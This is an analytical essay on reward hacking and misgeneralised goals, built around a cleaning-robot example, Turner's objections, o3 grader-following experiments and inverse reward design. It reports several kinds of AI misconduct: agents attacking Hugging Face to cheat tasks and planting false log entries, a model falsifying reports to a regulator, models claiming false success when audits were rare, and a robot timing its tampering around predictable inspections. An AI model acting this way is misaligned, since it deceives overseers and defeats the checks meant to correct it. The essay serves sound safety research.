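The evidence has weaknesses. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which made errors and sometimes described the behaviour too charitably. These analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the attack. At least 7% of the transcripts also contained false entries that the attacking agents had created while testing ways to disguise their actions. METR found only small, obvious cases of such entries and can't rule out having missed subtler ones.

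The incident shows that capable agents can find options that nobody intended to give them. It is harder to establish how they would have behaved without those options. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, which ExploitGym's creators estimate make up 30–40% of the total. It would be useful to run the same agents on solvable tasks only, or to give them the impossible tasks in an environment where they really couldn't contact each other. METR had no access to the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

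## Objections that the argument overstates the danger

Some researchers think that trained systems usually don't optimise a reward function, in which case an ambiguous reward might never produce an agent that acts on the wrong reward function. Transcripts don't show whether a language model optimises one.

### Does training produce agents that pursue reward?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reinforcement learning builds habits and values, and that a desire for reward is unlikely to be the main value. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the routines that led to it, such as "if rubbish is in view, pick it up". The robot wasn't thinking about the button at the time, so training doesn't strengthen any plan to get it pressed. If the robot later finds out how the button works, it still has no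 motive to press it.

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward when it can either get reward or complete the task, but not both. Covering the sensor and leaving the room dirty would be one such choice.

One could reply that training selects agents that collect a lot of reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce animals that try to maximise it. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as it favours agents that seek reward.

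This answer describes the same ambiguity in what the trained agent pursues instead of in the reward signal. It gives designers a reason to worry less about the signal itself, but an agent that seeks red objects will still go wrong once it can reach red objects that aren't goals.

Turner also expects an intelligent agent to leave the button alone to protect its values. A robot that cares about tidying up can predict that pressing the button would make it care about button presses, and then less rubbish would end up in the bin. Turner therefore advises keeping the button out of the agent's reach until the agent can predict what pressing it would do. In the argument about capability gains, training first and giving access to the reward later is the dangerous order. The disagreement is about what the agent has learned by the time it gets access. If it has learned to value clean rooms, late access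 is fairly safe, but if it has learned to value "clean" readings, keeping the cloth away only postpones the tampering. Even an agent that values clean rooms might interfere, because, as Quintin Pope points out in a comment Turner quotes, an agent might want control of the button to prevent changes to its values.

A later note limits Turner's essay to "model-free policy gradient" methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a model of the world. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern disagrees with Turner and considers reward the target for a broad range of algorithms. The clearest cases are agents that choose the plan with the highest predicted reward, like the robots with frozen reward models, and Turner's account of habits doesn't apply to them.

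*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* defends the theorems on reward learning differently, arguing that they concern the problem of choosing actions for a goal, whatever algorithm the agent uses. A chess program can learn to play well by imitating people, but it needs something like reward maximisation to invent strategies far beyond human play. The agenda therefore predicts that engineers will at some point give an AI system a reward function to optimise in a large, open-ended domain. The argument about capability gains would then apply to that system without any assumption about how training shapes goals.

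Language models raise a difficulty that Turner mentions but doesn't analyse. The robot with the button starts out with no thoughts about reward, but a language model has been trained on text about graders and reward models before its reinforcement learning begins. *Demand characteristics* compares such a model to a volunteer in a psychology experiment who guesses the purpose of the study and behaves accordingly. If guessing what the grader checks earns a high reward, training will strengthen the guessing, even if the model has no harmful goal. This is Turner's mechanism with a different starting point, and Turner has since accepted that it weakens the original case.

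The o3 experiments by Højmark and colleagues support this reply. Documents about the grader's preferences affected whether the model kept its promises, which they should hardly have done if keeping promises were simply a habit. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended on its beliefs about the grader in a second test, where the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. To check that their method doesn't always point to the grader, the researchers trained three copies of another model, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users slightly favored the grader, perhaps because the original model already leaned that way.

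But a model can care about the grader's opinion without being a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. The checkpoint that broke its promise did so to complete the task. In a transcript that comes closer to reward optimization, a user asked for a random odd number, stray text in the prompt suggested that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered "4". Højmark and colleagues say they picked their transcripts for effect, so this one doesn't show how common such answers are.

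Other results support Turner's view. The models that Denison and colleagues trained on gameable tasks rewrote their reward in only 0.14% of trials. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model learned to cheat in training and sometimes found new ways to cheat elsewhere, but showed little other misbehaviour. There is therefore better evidence that models follow the grader in certain contexts than that they would take control of their reward whenever they could.

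### The argument restated for habits

The four steps can be stated without reward functions. Several policies fit the training data and behave identically in every state the agent reaches in training. A capability gain leads the agent to new states, where these policies differ, and the agent may have learned one that behaves badly there.

Suppose the cleaning robot also gets a sensor reading just before it acts. It could learn "clean when you see dirt" or "clean when the reading is 'dirty'", and no training data would distinguish the two habits. Suppose it also presses the dead button on 1.4% of steps, like the noisy demonstrator. Once the button controls an arm, the cloth will land on the sensor after an average of about 71 steps. The robot will then keep cleaning if it learned the first habit, but stop permanently if it learned the second.

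The owner then has a dirty room, just as she would with a robot that optimises signal reward. But this robot covered the sensor by accident, and it starts cleaning again if she removes the cloth. A robot that optimises signal reward would put the cloth back and might hide it better. Restated for habits, the argument still implies that failures will happen, but no longer that the agent will work to cause or prolong them.

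That stronger prediction requires an agent that at least sometimes chooses new actions for their expected consequences. The agents that attacked Hugging Face made elaborate plans based on what they had read about a scorer, whether or not any single reward function describes their behaviour.

### Which candidate does learning favour?

The theorems about changed dynamics prove that bad reward functions fit the data, but not that learning selects them. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) add that the compatibility test of Skalse and colleagues only sorts problems into safe and unsafe. If the reward functions that fit the data differ only slightly, a wrong one may do nearly as well as the right one.

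There are reasons to expect learning to favour the signal over the outcome, which would make the objection less reassuring. In the cleaning room, outcome reward and signal reward are about equally simple to write down, but signal reward may be easier to learn. The robot receives the reading as a single "clean" or "dirty", while it has to recognise the state of the room from a camera picture. A network that receives both may well come to rely on the reading.

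Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu raised a similar concern about more capable systems in their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose people train an AI system to answer questions, and reward the answers that look right to them. The system could learn to report what it knows, or it could learn to predict what a person would conclude from the evidence. Both give the same answers whenever the person would be right. To report what it knows, the system has to translate from its own model of the world into human terms, which may become harder as that model becomes more complex. Predicting the person doesn't become harder in the same way, because the person hasn't changed. If so, a capability gain would expose an existing ambiguity and also make the system more likely to learn to predict the judgment that determines its reward.

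This is a theoretical possibility, and training can also favour something that is neither the outcome nor the signal. Højmark and colleagues describe an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of a level, and the agent learned to run to the right. They also mention a program for diagnosing pneumonia that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray. These cases are evidence against the hope that learning naturally favours the intended objective, but they don't show that it favours the signal.

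The variety of training tasks might create such a preference. If a model practises 100 kinds of task equally often over 10,000 episodes, a habit that helps with only one of them is reinforced in at most 100 episodes, whereas working out what the grader checks can help in all 10,000. Turner acknowledges that broad training may strengthen reasoning about reward in this way. A reader commenting on *Physics of RL* praises the post for formalising the idea, but adds that the effect depends on practice on one task carrying over to others.

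But doing what the instructions ask is just as general as doing what the grader rewards, so variety alone doesn't favour either as long as the grader is always right. Mistakes by the grader favour doing what it rewards. If it rewards the wrong behaviour in 1% of the 10,000 episodes, following the grader earns more than following the instructions in those 100 and never earns less. The data then favour signal reward and are no longer ambiguous.

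The o3 model's growing tendency to follow its grader is hard to interpret, because the graders in a real training run probably make mistakes. The trend could come from those mistakes rather than from any preference between candidates that fit equally well. A training run in which researchers had verified every grade would help separate the two explanations.

The o3 run isn't the only sign that models take their graders into account. Højmark and colleagues cite reports by Anthropic on its Claude models. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including ones where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. The model had apparently been using that representation to earn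 reward, but this doesn't show that it would follow the grader against its developers' wishes.

### Gradual gains and continued training

Abilities often grow in small steps while training continues. Suppose the robot's arm becomes long enough to reach the sensor halfway through training, and the owner sets the rewards by looking at the room. The robot covers the sensor once, gets no reward because the room is still dirty, and goes back to cleaning. This removes the ambiguity. Højmark and colleagues accept that, in general, when a model represents its target incorrectly, "continued training typically reduces such errors".

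The correction works because the owner looks at the room. If the reward comes from the sensor, covering the sensor earns 0.95 on the first step and cleaning earns 0.8, so further training strengthens the tampering.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment in which models answered questions and reported whether their answers were correct. When audits were infrequent, the models learned to claim success whether or not it was true. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, which tested language models in four environments with deliberate loopholes, warns that standard performance monitoring can miss such problems. The measured score rises both when a model improves and when it tampers. The paper recommends auditing the reward mechanism and the channels that carry evaluations.

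How often does the owner have to check? Suppose she inspects the room at random with probability p on each step, and bases the reward for that step on what she sees. Covering the sensor and then waiting is now worth

10(1 − p) − 0.05,

which is less than the 8 from always cleaning if p is above 0.195. She therefore has to inspect about one step in five. If she also fines the robot 9 whenever she finds a dirty room under a "clean" reading, one step in fifty is enough.

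Fines matter even more if honesty earns nothing. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for claiming that its answer is correct and 0 for admitting a mistake. If a failed audit only takes away the 1, then at any audit rate below 100%, lying about a wrong answer has a higher expected reward than admitting the mistake. With a fine of 9, lying has the higher expected reward only if fewer than one answer in ten is audited.

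These numbers apply to an agent that maximises the rewards it receives. A robot needs far fewer inspections if it uses feedback to learn what its owner wants and can tell which rewards came from an inspection. A single inspection that gives no reward for a dirty room with a covered sensor then rules out signal reward.

The checks also have to be unpredictable. A robot that knows when the owner will look can clean on those steps and wait with the sensor covered on the others. It earns 0.8 on inspected steps, as an honest robot would, and 1 on the rest, so it does better than the honest robot as long as any steps go unchecked. No fine can deter it, because the owner never catches it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the o3 study, describes a similar problem with training against misbehaviour. The training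 may change the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards without changing its preferences. The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong objective is to add training cases where pursuing that objective leads to different behaviour from pursuing the right one. But a model that correctly predicts the grader will also do well on the new cases.

Small steps in ability don't guarantee early warnings either. Under signal reward, the robot that sometimes fails to hang the cloth doesn't try until it would succeed about 30% of the time, so the owner sees no clumsy early attempts to correct. The next capability gain may then let the robot fake what she sees during an inspection. Continued training is a good answer to the argument if the designers have a check that the agent can't influence or predict, and they renew it as the agent's abilities grow.

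### Agents that know their reward is uncertain

The agent could also be more careful about the ambiguity. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a robot should treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environment she had in mind when she wrote it. If she never considered lava, the robot can't tell from the missing penalty whether she would mind it driving through lava.

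Their method describes each route by a list of features φ, such as the number of grass cells it crosses, and gives each feature a weight in the reward. Let φ̃ be the average features of the behaviour that the written reward function produces in training. The robot assumes that the designer was good, though not perfect, at choosing a function that works well there. The probability that her true weights are w is then proportional to

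P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the robot's initial belief, and β measures how skilled it assumes the designer is. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward function the designer could have written, so that weights that give high reward to all behaviour don't get an advantage. If the training environment contains no lava, the weight on lava doesn't affect the exponential or Z(w), so the robot remains as uncertain about lava as before. It then samples some likely sets of weights and chooses the route with the best worst-case reward across them.

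Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds where the robot had to reach a target. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In a version resembling the problem of telling an outcome from its signal, two sensors identified the terrain and always agreed in training. On the test maps, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. A robot that took its reward function literally could head for the lava, but the cautious robot went to the target both sensors agreed on.

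In a harder version, the robot saw only 50 raw measurements per cell, and nothing identified lava as a separate terrain. The cautious robot still avoided lava when the designer's reward function used the raw measurements. All the methods did much worse when the reward function relied on a program that sorted each cell into one of the familiar terrains. The program sometimes classified lava as the target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot faced a harder inference, because it had to find a weighted sum of the raw measurements that explained behaviour planned on the sorted terrain.

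Suppose λ could be anything from 0 to 1 in the cleaning robot example. With an effort penalty of 0.2, always cleaning is worth 8 whatever λ is, while covering the sensor and then waiting could be worth as little as −0.05, so a robot that prepares for the worst case keeps cleaning. Averaging over the possible values of λ gives less protection. If they are all equally likely, covering and waiting is worth 4.95 on average, so a robot that averages also cleans at this penalty. If the penalty rises to 0.6, always cleaning is worth only 4, and the robot that averages covers the sensor, while the worst-case robot still cleans.

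Such caution also makes the robot avoid good things it hasn't seen before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. Suppose the cleaning robot gets a steam mop that reduces the effort penalty to 0.05 but leaves the floor wet, and the floor was never wet in training. If the owner doesn't mind, always mopping is worth 9.5. A robot that allows that she might hate wet floors will stick to its old method and give up 1.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer further questions will be the key to using this uncertainty well.

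Lazzati and Metelli show how to measure the remaining uncertainty. In their demonstration, a program estimates how strongly a simulated person prefers one driving policy to another. The true answer is 0.39, but six pieces of feedback leave every answer from −0.62 to 1.02 possible. The program returns the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, while the answer from an arbitrary candidate could be wrong by 1.64. For the cleaning robot, the advantage of covering and waiting over always cleaning lies between −8.05 and 1.95, so the midpoint is −3.05 and the possible error is 5. An engineer who sees such a large possible error before connecting the arm knows that the data can't establish which policy is better.

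Their algorithm only compares two given policies, but they also propose a general rule, which is to choose the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best option, under any candidate reward function, is smallest. This rule resembles the caution of inverse reward design but can lead to different behaviour. Always cleaning could fall short by as much as 1.95, if λ is 1, and covering the sensor and waiting could fall short by as much as 8.05, if λ is 0. Under the rule, the robot chooses at random, covering the sensor and waiting with a probability of 19.5% and otherwise always cleaning, because its expected shortfall is then at most 1.57. If the candidates include a reward function that gives a reward of 3 for a false reading, the probability of covering the sensor rises to 73%. The rule counts an unnecessarily clean room as a loss too, so a robot that follows it isn't especially reluctant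 to tamper.

Both methods protect against the danger only if the true reward function, or something close to it, is among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that perceives terrain only as colour values and can learn only reward functions that are weighted sums of those values. Probably no such sum represents what the designer wants. In the cleaning room, if the engineers consider only reward functions that depend on the reading and the effort, covering the sensor is the best action under every candidate that fits the data. Even the most cautious robot will then cover it, because its caution depends on disagreement among the candidates.
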